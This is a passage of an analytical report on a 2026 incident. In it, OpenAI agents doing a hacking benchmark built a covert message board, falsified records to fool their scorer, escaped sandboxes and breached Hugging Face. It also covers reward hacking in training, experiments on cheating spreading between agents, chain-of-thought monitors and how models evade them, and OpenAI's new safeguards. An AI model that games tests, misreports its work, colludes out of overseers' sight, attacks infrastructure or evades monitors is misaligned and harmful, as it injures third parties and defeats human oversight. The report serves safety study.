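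Agents thought the scorer would look for the first place in a transcript where the flag appeared and disqualify them, even with a correct flag, if they had not yet carried out the proper attack. They called an agent that had already seen its flag "poisoned", and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at theirs. In about 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed, agents also falsified parts of their records to fool the scorer. In the cases METR saw, none of them wrote of wanting to fool people.

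The belief also helps show what the agents knew. An agent that had innocently misunderstood its task would have handed in the flag and stopped. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days on a problem that existed only if they thought their shortcut broke the rules. This shows that the agents knew they were cheating on the test, and the evidence doesn't depend on a handful of quotations or on how anyone classified them. We still depend on what the agents wrote to learn what they thought about attacking Hugging Face.

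### Clues about the scorer, or answers?

The usual account of the breach is that the agents went to Hugging Face to steal answers. OpenAI wrote in its first statement that the models had guessed that Hugging Face might host solutions to ExploitGym and had looked for secret information to cheat with. The next day, Willison (2026) summarised the aim as cheating on the test "by stealing the answers". In August, OpenAI still described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

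METR reached a different view. It studied the 100 agents that joined the attack between about 08:00 and 09:00 UTC on 11 July, the hour when the most agents joined. An AI model labelled each agent's transcript with every reason the agent expressed for joining.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
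| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the agent's target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

The AI model also labeled each agent with one primary motive. The motive was understanding the scorer or getting its source code for about 60% of agents, and finding solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30%.

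The usual account is partly right, since 89 of the 100 agents showed an interest in solutions or past attempts. But it leaves out what most of them wanted first. It also confuses two kinds of "answer", the flag and a working attack through the assigned flaw. The agents could already get the flags, but they lacked a working attack, which would have satisfied the check they expected. A stolen attack could help an agent whose task had a solution. Many agents were confident that theirs had none, so they expected no attack to steal, and a clue about how to get past the scorer was more useful to them.

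The two motives are hard to separate in practice, because a record of someone else's attempt at a task might both contain a working attack and reveal how the scorer judged it. METR thinks many of the agents that looked for such records may have wanted them for something other than a solution. JAN183411, which became one of the attack's leading coordinators, hoped to find hidden records from earlier agents with exactly the same task. It reasoned that even if those agents had all failed, their records could contain new ideas, and that it had a large enough budget to help others as well.

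Some of the agents' hopes had little basis. A few thought that Hugging Face might host part of the scorer. PHASEONE[big] hoped that the company's systems might supply the programs the agents had to attack, in which case the agents could have swapped in easier ones. METR could not establish why any agent believed this. Often agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just expected to find something useful.

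### How reliable are the labels?

METR did not have time to inspect the labels carefully. The analyst, GPT-5.6 Sol, had played a small part in the attack, and METR found that it often took on the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and given it a harmless description. The AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR asked a second AI analyst to review the case. The second analyst suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because the agent had approval from the message board. The hesitant agent made the same mistake when it read "GO". METR noticed no case in which Sol lied in its analysis, but is not confident that it would have caught one.

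The 100 chosen agents all joined after 38148c had shown that Hugging Face's protections could fail, when there was already excitement on the board about the discovery, so we can't learn much from them about the agents that had started looking at the site two days earlier. PHASEONE10841, for example, first became interested in Hugging Face because of a dataset of another model's attempts at a related benchmark.

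Even so, METR is probably right about which motive came first. Most of the work on the board before the attack concerned the scorer, and agents that already had their flags had an obvious reason to care about it. The 60% and 30% figures are much less certain, because a different reader could easily move agents from one group to the other.

Findings that something rarely happened need more caution. METR reports that agents rarely reasoned about deceiving people and almost never considered reporting the attack. A lenient reader is likely to miss such cases, and METR accepts that its searches could have overlooked a few serious ones. Another search found no agents that shaped their written reasoning to mislead the scorer. That is some reason to take the reasoning at face value, although the same model did the search.

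If the agents had wanted only solutions, a developer could remove much of the temptation by keeping solutions out of reach. But an agent that wants to know how its work will be judged has a reason to search any system that might hold a clue, even when no solution exists, so its developer will find it harder to predict where it will look.

### Risking their own task for the group

Only 21 of the 100 agents gave helping others as a reason for joining the attack, but helping was much more common on the board as a whole. METR found that agents usually shared their discoveries even when doing so didn't help with their own task. It saw only a few agents explicitly offer help in exchange for help, and did not notice any trying to benefit from others' work without contributing.

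One agent considered keeping a newly found flaw to itself. In METR's paraphrase, it thought this might be unfair, because the others had tasks and deadlines of their own. It also observed that its task didn't tell the agents to help each other, and that the board was therefore risky.

Self-interest can explain much of the sharing, because a general way past the scorer would have helped every agent, including the one that contributed an idea. But self-interest is a poor explanation for the experiments in which an agent put its own task at risk and could not use the result.

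The agents needed such experiments because submitting a solution ended an agent's run, so no agent could watch the scorer and then act on what it had seen. On 9 July, agents that had nearly used up their budgets began arranging for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had submitted. A malfunction could have spoiled their own result. One agent reasoned that it would never see the evidence itself, but that providing it would be altruistic.

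These efforts produced little. Early volunteers set off several false alarms and apologised to the board. A later volunteer, with technical help from about half a dozen others, learned one small detail of how OpenAI started the scorer. METR reports no experiment in which the agents were told that the check did not exist.

Other experiments probably ended the runs of the agents that tried them. On the evening of 9 July, all the volunteers in one experiment suddenly stopped posting, and another agent warned the others not to repeat it. METR found that seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning. No more than four stopped in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. METR did not confirm that the experiment was the cause.

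It is hard to tell how freely the agents volunteered. The agent that tried to put off its promised test had first reasoned, "We should obey collective," which sounds more like obedience than generosity. When another agent pressed it to go ahead, it wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but that keeping its word was fair. It also considered how useful the result would be to the others, and how little its own chances were worth now that it was poisoned.

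An agent called EARLY[big] had more to lose than most volunteers, who were close to the end of their budgets, because it still had a very large one. It worried that finishing early would help the team but forfeit its own chance. Others urged it to make the sacrifice. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," it concluded. "Sacrifice rational." METR could not determine how the experiment turned out. EARLY[big] thought its chances were nearly gone because it had already seen its flag, but OpenAI's scorer would have accepted that flag.

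## Did training or the test produce the behaviour?

Training and the test both contributed. In training, OpenAI's models earned reward for getting around obstacles. In July, the company gave some of them several days to work on tasks that were probably impossible. It is much harder to say which mattered more. If the test did, OpenAI could make a repeat much less likely by removing broken tasks and cutting task budgets, but if training did, the same habits could appear in ordinary work.

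OpenAI's explanation now includes both training and the test. Its page *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, which has entries from July to September 2026, attributes the intrusion to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

### What OpenAI found in its training records

After the breach, OpenAI reviewed millions of past attempts at training and test tasks, including those from the reinforcement learning runs used to train the internal research model.

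In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed their environment more often as the run went on. OpenAI says they mostly searched for hidden files or the code that grades the task, inspected network and system settings, and tested the limits of their tools. They probed most often when a tool or internet connection they expected was missing or broken.

OpenAI also looked for communication between agents that were supposed to work alone. The overall rate stayed roughly level during the run, but more serious communication, such as passing data to another agent, rose sharply. OpenAI describes agents' use of improvised channels in training as rare, so the rise started from a low level.

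The company writes that training reinforced the probing, and that this "may have contributed" to the research model's tendency to use similar techniques in the July test.

Caution is reasonable because OpenAI has published these trends for only one run, and the probing trend for only part of it. OpenAI had also tuned its monitors with hindsight, which helps them find more cases but doesn't by itself explain a rise over time. A bigger difficulty is that models become more capable during training, so the rate could rise either because reward strengthened the habit or because the agents got better at something they had been trying from the start.

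The build-up of notes could also explain the rise in serious communication, even if the model had not changed. Agents were already using the first message board in May and June, and as they left more notes, later agents had more to find and answer.

### How reward reinforced two shortcuts

Two examples from the review make the effect of reward easier to see.

In one, an agent had to write its own version of a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and check whether the outputs matched, which is a legitimate way to work out what a program does. But the agent found a flaw in this testing tool that gave it access to the original code. It wondered in its chain of thought whether this was allowed, then decided, "We just need solve. Fine." It copied the code into its submission and received a high reward.

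Training then made the model more likely to behave that way again. A reward for the final result strengthens whatever the agent did to reach it, useful or not. Here that included looking for a flaw in the testing tool, and probably dismissing a doubt about permission.

In the other example, an agent had to publish a post on a social media site running inside its test environment. The post had to show a particular update time, but the site gave the agent no way to set one. The agent looked around and found that its browser had far more control over the computer than it needed. It used this to take over the machine and change the time. The post then met the requirement, so the agent received its reward.

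The library task could be solved honestly, and reward could have reinforced an honest solution. The agent with the post could meet the requirement only by going outside its permissions, so an honest attempt would have failed. Broken tasks are especially harmful in training because only attempts that cheat can succeed.

OpenAI says it tries to repair broken tasks but cannot ensure that every task has an intended solution. Its training runs are very large, its infrastructure is sometimes unstable, and small configuration errors are hard to spot. The spreadsheet and protein-file tasks that led agents to leave their first notes in May were also broken, and neither involved hacking.

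After OpenAI's Black Hat talk, Willison suspected that training was key to what went wrong, because the trouble had started while the company was training a new model. The two examples support that suspicion but do not show how much of the July behaviour came from training. OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but it has not published how many training attempts earned reward by cheating. A few cases among millions would probably have had much less influence than frequent cheating.

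### From permitted teamwork to improvised channels

OpenAI's models learn to use an official teamwork tool, which lets a model start a few other agents and give each one part of the job. In these tasks, cooperation helps an agent earn reward.

The company believes its models applied what they had learned from this to situations outside the original training. In rare cases, agents without the collaboration tool found their own ways to communicate, often through notes that one agent had left as a memory aid. In an invented example that OpenAI calls highly representative, an agent posts its answer to one test question and asks for the answer to another. OpenAI says training then reinforced this behaviour too.

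This would help explain why the July agents were so quick to cooperate. A researcher suggested to METR that the same training might explain why agents treated requests on the board as instructions. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, because that was outside the agreed scope of its work.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the evidence it has published is mainly that the permitted and unpermitted teamwork look alike. Models also learn from human writing, in which people often leave messages for one another, so an agent might have done the same without any training in teamwork. Comparing the model with one trained without the collaboration tool would help show whether that training produced the behaviour.

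When OpenAI repaired the package repository in early July, it accidentally tested whether the research model had retained the habit of communicating with other agents. The repair erased the old notes, but the model had trained while the first board and the unintended internet access were available. On 8 July, two days after the fresh repository came into service, agents were communicating again by a different method. The agent that started the main board that day had no information about a different board that others had opened about five hours earlier. This is some of the best evidence that the tendency was in the model and not only in the notes. But the conditions that could have produced the first board had also returned, including tasks the agents could not complete and a repository they all shared.

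### The tasks that no model had solved

The best evidence that the test mattered is that nearly all the tasks agents discussed on the message board were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved, despite many attempts. These 198 tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym's 898 tasks but 93% of those discussed on the board.

This means that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as one of the other 700:

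(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

If the agents discussed 100 tasks, 93 would come from the 198 unsolved tasks (about 47% of them) and seven from the other 700 (1%). An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the others, and this ratio is the same however many tasks the agents discussed. Because OpenAI rounded the 93%, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 44 to 51.

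If OpenAI counted each task once, at most about 213 of the 898 tasks appeared on the board. No more than 198 tasks were unsolved, and unsolved tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed there.

METR describes how an impossible task could lead an agent to the board. An agent that cannot make the assigned flaw work may try to use the package repository to get another version of the program, or instructions from the internet, and notice traces of other agents there. PHASEONE10841 had known for seven hours that it could create entries in the repository before it decided its task was impossible and used one to ask for help.

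However, an unsolved task is not necessarily impossible, and Wang and colleagues' paper does not estimate how many of the benchmark's tasks are impossible. They estimated that 60–70% were solvable with the target programs' standard defences switched off, according to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a blog post whose author emailed them. That leaves roughly 270 to 360 impossible tasks, and probably more if OpenAI left the defences on.

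According to OpenAI's figures, its models had solved 700 tasks, or 78%, which is more than the benchmark's designers thought possible. The designers may have been too pessimistic. OpenAI's scorer may also explain the difference, because it checked only the flag. If the company scored earlier attempts the same way, some of the 700 "solved" tasks may have no solution through the assigned flaw. The 198 would then understate how many agents had tasks they could not complete within the rules.

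Models also don't always look for another way in when a task is impossible. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after deciding that the assigned flaw was unusable. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged about 14 minutes per task, although it had two hours. In a few other cases, agents decided the flaw was unusable and began searching the target for new ones.

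The models had the same tasks, so their responses probably differed because their developers had trained them differently, though the software that ran the agents also varied. Giving up is not always the better response. Claude Opus 4.7 solved only seven tasks, and stronger models solved many more, so it must have abandoned some that were possible.

### Longer budgets

OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it gave agents a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than its products offer. Agents on the research model were more likely to find and use the message board at higher reasoning effort. OpenAI says agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning were mainly responsible for the breach. Some ran for days, whereas agents in Wang and colleagues' main experiments had two hours.

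Longer budgets may have mattered because agents turned to riskier methods after failing for a long time, and OpenAI reports that some did. But an agent that runs longer also has more chances to come across the board, even if it becomes no more willing to take risks.

The same problem affects the comparison between solved and unsolved tasks. An agent's run ends when it solves its task, while an agent with an impossible task may continue until its budget runs out, so unsolved tasks would appear more often on the board even if failure had no effect on an agent's willingness to break rules. Agents also have more reason to mention a task when they are stuck on it. The ratio of 47 describes which tasks agents discussed, so it does not mean that an impossible task made an agent 47 times as likely to escape.

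OpenAI could address some of this by publishing participation rates for each combination of task and budget. It has not said whether it assigned budgets at random. If it did, the rise in participation with reasoning effort would be good evidence that larger budgets caused agents to find the board. If it gave harder tasks larger budgets, the effects of budget and task difficulty would be hard to separate.

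Comparing the two models might also help. OpenAI gave METR the transcripts from the July test that mentioned the main board, 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models worked on the same benchmark and could reach the same repository. If OpenAI launched similar numbers of each with similar budgets, the difference would suggest that the research model's training mattered a great deal. But the company has not published the number of launches or the budgets.

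### Why most agents never joined

About 1,200 agents used the board, out of at least tens of thousands. That was 6% if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, or 2.4% if it launched 50,000.

Impossible tasks alone cannot explain which agents took part. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the benchmark, about 4,400 had one of the 198 unsolved tasks. Even if all 1,200 participants came from that group, nearly three-quarters of it stayed off the board. If OpenAI launched more agents, the share that stayed off was larger.

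But the low overall rate does not mean that most agents would have refused to take part. Task and budget seem to have had a large effect on which agents reached the board, and many may have solved their task or run out of budget before they found it. Of the agents already established on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

That willingness could have come from training, from what the agents saw other agents doing, or from both.

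### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Vaid, of Harvard Business School, tested how much an agent's behaviour depends on what it sees other agents do. Vaid set out the methods and predictions in advance, then ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. The agents ran on released models with no further training, so changes in behaviour within a model came from the situation.

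Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade changing the tests or writing code that recognised particular test inputs. An agent that could not complete the task could write "ABORT" and explain why. Breaking the rules to pass the faulty test counted as cheating.

In most team experiments, agents could also read a record of code that teammates had submitted. Code that passed the tests, including the faulty one, usually carried the label "accepted". The main results for GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from the same family as GPT-5.6 Sol, were:

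| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agents' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed and almost always rejected | 34% |

These percentages come from several experiments and depend on details of the set-up. In one experiment, a single sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat. In another, 44% of agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat, and 96% did when it contained one.

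Seeing others fail also increased cheating. No agents cheated when the record was empty, but 14% did after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test. Agents on the July board saw many others that were stuck and some that had found ways to cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network was a planted cheater. On one programming problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. In networks working on a different problem, agents made 3,055 submissions without cheating once, so the planted cheater did not always lead others to cheat.

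These results make it more plausible that the July board changed how agents behaved. One of the attackers gave a similar reason for continuing, saying that its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. But Vaid's agents had to write only a few lines of forbidden code, and in most experiments Vaid supplied the first cheat. The July agents went much further, starting their own board and attacking a real company.

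The experiments also suggest that a model's training affects how easily others influence it. In 84 trials, Claude Opus 5.5 saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, and it reported the faulty test every time. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain this, although the study included only one Anthropic model.

In Vaid's tests, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared with the conversation. If the July agents had picked up the habit only from messages, it should have weakened considerably when OpenAI erased the first board. They soon built a new one, which points towards training, though Vaid tested different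 models on much smaller offences.

*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that also set up a message board, exchanging thousands of messages while working on a web research benchmark rather than a hacking test. This makes it less likely that such behaviour requires a hacking assignment, although agents on a difficult research task might also get stuck.

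### An experiment that could separate the causes

OpenAI could separate the effects of training and the test by varying them independently. It could train one copy of a model on the original tasks, including those that rewarded cheating, and another copy on the same tasks after staff had repaired or removed the faulty ones. A third copy could train without the collaboration tool, to test whether teamwork generalised from training.

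Researchers would then give each copy a mix of solvable and impossible tasks, with short or long budgets assigned at random. The agents would work in a sealed imitation of the July environment, where apparent routes to the internet led only to other test machines. Some would work alone, while others would find messages from agents that had already cheated. The researchers would record how many agents tried to leave their permitted area and how long each took to try.

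If the test was mainly responsible, all the copies would start breaking out when given impossible tasks and long budgets. If training was mainly responsible, the copy rewarded for cheating would break out much more often than the others, even on solvable tasks. The July evidence suggests a third result, in which the copies behave similarly on ordinary tasks but differ widely on impossible ones. In that case, fixing either the training or the test would prevent many of the break-outs.

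A cheaper experiment would compare copies of the research model saved at different points in its training. But the later copies would also be more capable, so they might break out more often for that reason alone.

METR could not run even the less demanding experiment, because OpenAI had shut down the research model and made it unavailable even to its own researchers. Outside researchers could still vary the tasks and budgets with GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model played the smaller part in the breach.

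## Would stronger safeguards have stopped it?

Stronger safeguards would probably have stopped the breach if someone had acted on the alarm. OpenAI has since tested three that were missing in July: the set-up of its commercial products, an automatic reviewer of risky actions, and chain-of-thought monitoring. It reports that each would have prevented or caught much of what the agents did. The case for monitoring is strongest because the July agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning, so the same monitoring may work less well on them.

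OpenAI ran all three tests itself and has published few details. It isn't obvious which way this would bias the results. Good results reassure customers, who get these safeguards in OpenAI's products, but they also make OpenAI's decision to leave the safeguards off in July look worse.

### What the product set-up would have changed

OpenAI's products combine a model with a system prompt and a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. OpenAI uses the system prompt in Codex, its coding agent, to encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. Its prompts for testing research models are shorter and more generic.

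After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model working on ExploitGym attacks infrastructure outside its task. OpenAI reports that a product's harness and system prompt can reduce this tendency more than 100-fold.

OpenAI's two August accounts differ on which product it tested. OpenAI names ChatGPT in its summary, but in the technical report it names ChatGPT in one passage and Codex in another. It may have tested both. In the Codex passage, it calls the experiments preliminary and reports that the tendency fell to less than 1% of its original level. OpenAI does not name the model it tested, and it had locked away the internal research model in late July. If it used GPT-5.6 Sol instead, the result applies to the model that played the smaller part in the breach.

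OpenAI has not published the rate it started from either. A 100-fold reduction could be a fall from 50% to 0.5% or from 1% to 0.01%. In a test with 20,000 agents, 100 would still attack infrastructure in the first case and two in the second.

The size of the July attack gives a rough idea of what such a reduction might mean. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the product set-up had cut the number of agents attacking Hugging Face, about 700, by a factor of 100:

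700 ÷ 100 = 7

Seven persistent agents might still have breached Hugging Face, only later. One agent started the main message board, and another, 38148c, found the exposed credentials and was the first to get past Hugging Face's protections. Those two would probably not have been among the seven, but agents often made the same discovery independently. On 9 July, for instance, two of them separately took control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. A test with 100 times as many agents would also cancel the gain, since the same rate would again produce 700 attackers.

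The illustration could also be too pessimistic. Most of the attackers joined after others had shown that the attack could work, and in Vaid's experiments, agents cheated far more often after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. If fewer agents had been willing to start, the rest would have had less to copy. But messages from other agents might have weakened the effect of the system prompt, and OpenAI does not say whether the agents in its test could read such messages.

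Many July agents had already worked out that Hugging Face was off limits, so an instruction to stay within bounds would have added little to what they knew. If the instruction reduced attacks this much anyway, OpenAI gave up a simple safeguard. The harness may also have contributed, for example by limiting how long an agent can work, and OpenAI has not separated its effect from that of the instruction. In either case, the product set-up suppresses a tendency that the model still has.

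### Reviewing actions before they run

In Codex, OpenAI's action reviewer checks any action that needs special permissions, and can block it or ask the user to confirm it. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI applied this reviewer to the records of some July agents and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

A reviewer that catches most, but not all, harmful steps could still stop an attack, because the steps happen in order and blocking any essential one is enough. But the July agents had days to look for other routes, and they shared the ones that worked. Old records can't show how they would have responded to being blocked, because no reviewer was in place. The agents did often reason about how to get past automated checks they met elsewhere.

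False alarms are a bigger problem in a hacking test than in ordinary programming because much of an agent's legitimate work looks dangerous. The reviewer has to distinguish an attack on the assigned target from an attack on the package repository, and blocking both would ruin the test. OpenAI has not published how often its reviewer would have flagged legitimate attacks.

OpenAI says its product filters would also have flagged the models' work on ExploitGym as unsafe, which is a defect in the filters. An automated test also has no user to ask for confirmation, so OpenAI would have needed staff to answer those requests or a rule that blocked every doubtful action.

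### An alarm more than a day earlier

OpenAI writes that if the monitoring system it had in place by late August had been running in July, the system would have caught "the initial relevant activity" and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI had tuned its monitors with hindsight by the time of this test, so they should do well on the July transcripts. A fairer test would use the monitors OpenAI had at the beginning of July on the same transcripts, but the company has not published such a result.

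Its conclusion is still believable, because the agents gave a monitor so many chances. Within three hours of the main message board's appearance, 53 agents had posted on it. Imagine a poor monitor that has only a 10% chance of noticing each of them. If those chances are independent, the probability that it misses all 53 is:

0.9⁵³ ≈ 0.004

That is less than half a percent. A real monitor's blind spot would apply to many agents at once, so its misses would not be independent and the true probability would be higher. But a large group that discusses its plans in writing is much easier to detect than one careful agent.

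A more sensitive monitor raises more false alarms. If it wrongly raised a severe alarm about 1% of 20,000 agents, staff would have 200 false alarms to check, which would take 100 hours at half an hour each. A rate of 1% is plausible because agents in a hacking test write about attacks all the time. OpenAI has not said how many false alarms its system would have raised in July.

"More than a day" is also vague, and OpenAI does not say which activity would have triggered the alarm. Agents first obtained Hugging Face's internal files at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. They had first reached the internet more than three days earlier, and had first run code in the container of Modal's customer about 44 hours earlier. An alarm 25 hours before the Hugging Face breach would fit "more than a day" but would have come too late for that customer. If the first internet access would have triggered the alarm, OpenAI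 could have claimed three days.

OpenAI already monitored many training runs, yet the research model's probing and unauthorised messages grew worse. Either the monitors did not cover that run, or they raised no alarm that led anyone to stop it. In August, OpenAI said only that it had not monitored every training run in which models used tools.

An alarm helps only if someone acts on it. Staff paged on 9 July might also have let the test continue if they were working under the same rules as the on-call staff of 27 June.

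### Models that reveal less of their reasoning

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for this kind of monitoring to work. The last is that the monitor recognises harm when shown the evidence. It may fail to do so because it is too weak or because it colludes with the model it is watching. There was plenty of evidence in July, when the agents were, in OpenAI's words, "highly explicit" in their reasoning about deceiving the scorer.

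Future models may be harder to monitor. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers expected. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out any reasoning, and they are better at controlling what they write when researchers tell them to. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

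*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study by Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues at OpenAI, suggests why. It measured how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control that reasoning on request. The better a model learns to predict text in the first stage of training, the more it can later work out without writing anything down. Some changes to a model's internal design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

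Wang, Low and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up, though they call their two measures imperfect stand-ins for how easily a monitor can catch a model. Developers work hard to improve text prediction, so they are unlikely to sacrifice it to keep models readable. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence linking prediction to unwritten reasoning and asks all the leading companies to publish their own figures.

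OpenAI writes in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that OpenAI's measure of control over the chain of thought rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

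OpenAI stresses that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. It also found no sign that the model hides secret reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. But the news outlet Transformer reports that Astra seems more likely to conceal incriminating reasoning when it suspects that someone is watching. It quotes OpenAI's judgement that such control over its reasoning "reduces the trustworthiness of [chain of thought] for detecting model alignment".

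The day before the release, Marcus (2026) objected to OpenAI's direction in *Red Alert*. The company had admitted that better monitoring might have prevented the Hugging Face breach, yet according to press reports it was exploring a technique that would make its models' thinking harder to follow. The objection is fair, although OpenAI could reply that its new monitors do not depend on written reasoning alone.

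### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI announced many of its changes on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and has added to them since. The table lists each change as OpenAI most recently described it.

| Measure | Most recent position (2026) |
|---|---|
| Isolation | Models train without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if a monitor finds that one has reached the internet (November) |
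| Monitoring | Compulsory for training and tests in which models at Sol's level or above use tools, and for all tool use by Astra inside OpenAI (August); also covers tool use by Astra's customers (September) |
| Response to alarms | For the most severe alarms, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false (August); an order to stop a research model takes effect within 35 seconds (November) |
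| Training | More rewards for stopping safely or asking for help when a task is broken (August) |
| Internal research model | Shut down, with its files in restricted storage (August) |
| Reinforcement learning | Two-week pause over, largest planned run still on hold (August); OpenAI describes resuming frontier training (October) |

The November details on isolation and stopping come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a news summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI had first cut off the sandboxes' outgoing connections on 20 July. It later removed the package repository from that research environment, eliminating both the agents' way out and the place where they left messages.

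OpenAI then used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, groups the weaknesses they found into escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. Agents had done all three in July. It is much better to find such weaknesses in a deliberate test, but the findings also suggest that the rebuilt environment was not secure at first.

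The monitoring rule closes an important gap. Before the breach, OpenAI decided what to monitor largely by the kind of work. The new rule depends on how capable the model is, so it would cover a research prototype OpenAI never intends to sell.

Under the new system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step as it generates text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and whatever reasoning is available. The system therefore relies less on the chain of thought than a monitor that only reads text, though OpenAI has not published how well it works when the text contains nothing suspicious. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, which will create pressure to monitor less.

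The 30-minute rule changes what happens when staff are unsure. In June, they could let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. For the most severe alarms, they now have to show that the alarm is false to keep the test running. OpenAI also aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors flag a problem, so pausing a test could take about an hour in all.

Taking an hour to respond would have been too slow to prevent the first theft from Hugging Face, because agents posted the company's production credentials on the message board 26 minutes after they first obtained its internal files. But it would have been fast enough to prevent the next stage, since more than eleven hours passed before an agent ran its own command on a Hugging Face server. If the alarm had come at the first internet access or the first message, a pause would have prevented both stages.

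The rule still depends on people. OpenAI "expects" staff to pause the activity, and in August it was still deciding which behaviours count as severe. It was also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page. The 35-second stop announced in November takes effect quickly, but only after somebody orders it.

### Is the new model better behaved?

OpenAI says it has put much of its new alignment training into its next generation of models. It reports that Astra is better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its permissions. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as Sol.

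These results are encouraging, but they do not show how Astra would behave in conditions like those of July. A model can do well on a test that resembles its training and still fail elsewhere, and it may behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September to explain which tests it had built after training, and how one test designed to tempt the model relates to the Hugging Face breach. It added that observing no failures does not prove the model is reliable in every setting.

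Weaker monitoring can also offset the benefit of better behaviour. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Sol seriously misbehaved ten times and its monitors missed one case in ten, while Astra did so five times and its monitors missed one in five. One case would go unnoticed for each model, so halving the flags need not halve the danger. Some of the fall in flags could even come from a model leaving less evidence of misbehaviour for its monitors to find.

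OpenAI now requires Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff can use them, and then restricts access for a period. The company paused work with Astra that did not meet the new safeguards until it could make that work comply.

### The training pause and the largest run

After the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, smaller training runs and tests continued under the new controls. Astra came out about six weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the breach. OpenAI says the safeguards came at great cost and delayed its research. Experts put the computing cost of the investigation alone at $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

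The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier run of this kind continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument about risk used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that standard an aspiration and was still working on a framework.

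The October post on containment has a section about resuming frontier training with stronger defences, so at least some of this training had apparently restarted or was about to, though it is unclear whether that includes the largest run. In August, OpenAI did not say how much evidence of alignment it would need to go ahead with that run.

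## Was this an isolated case?

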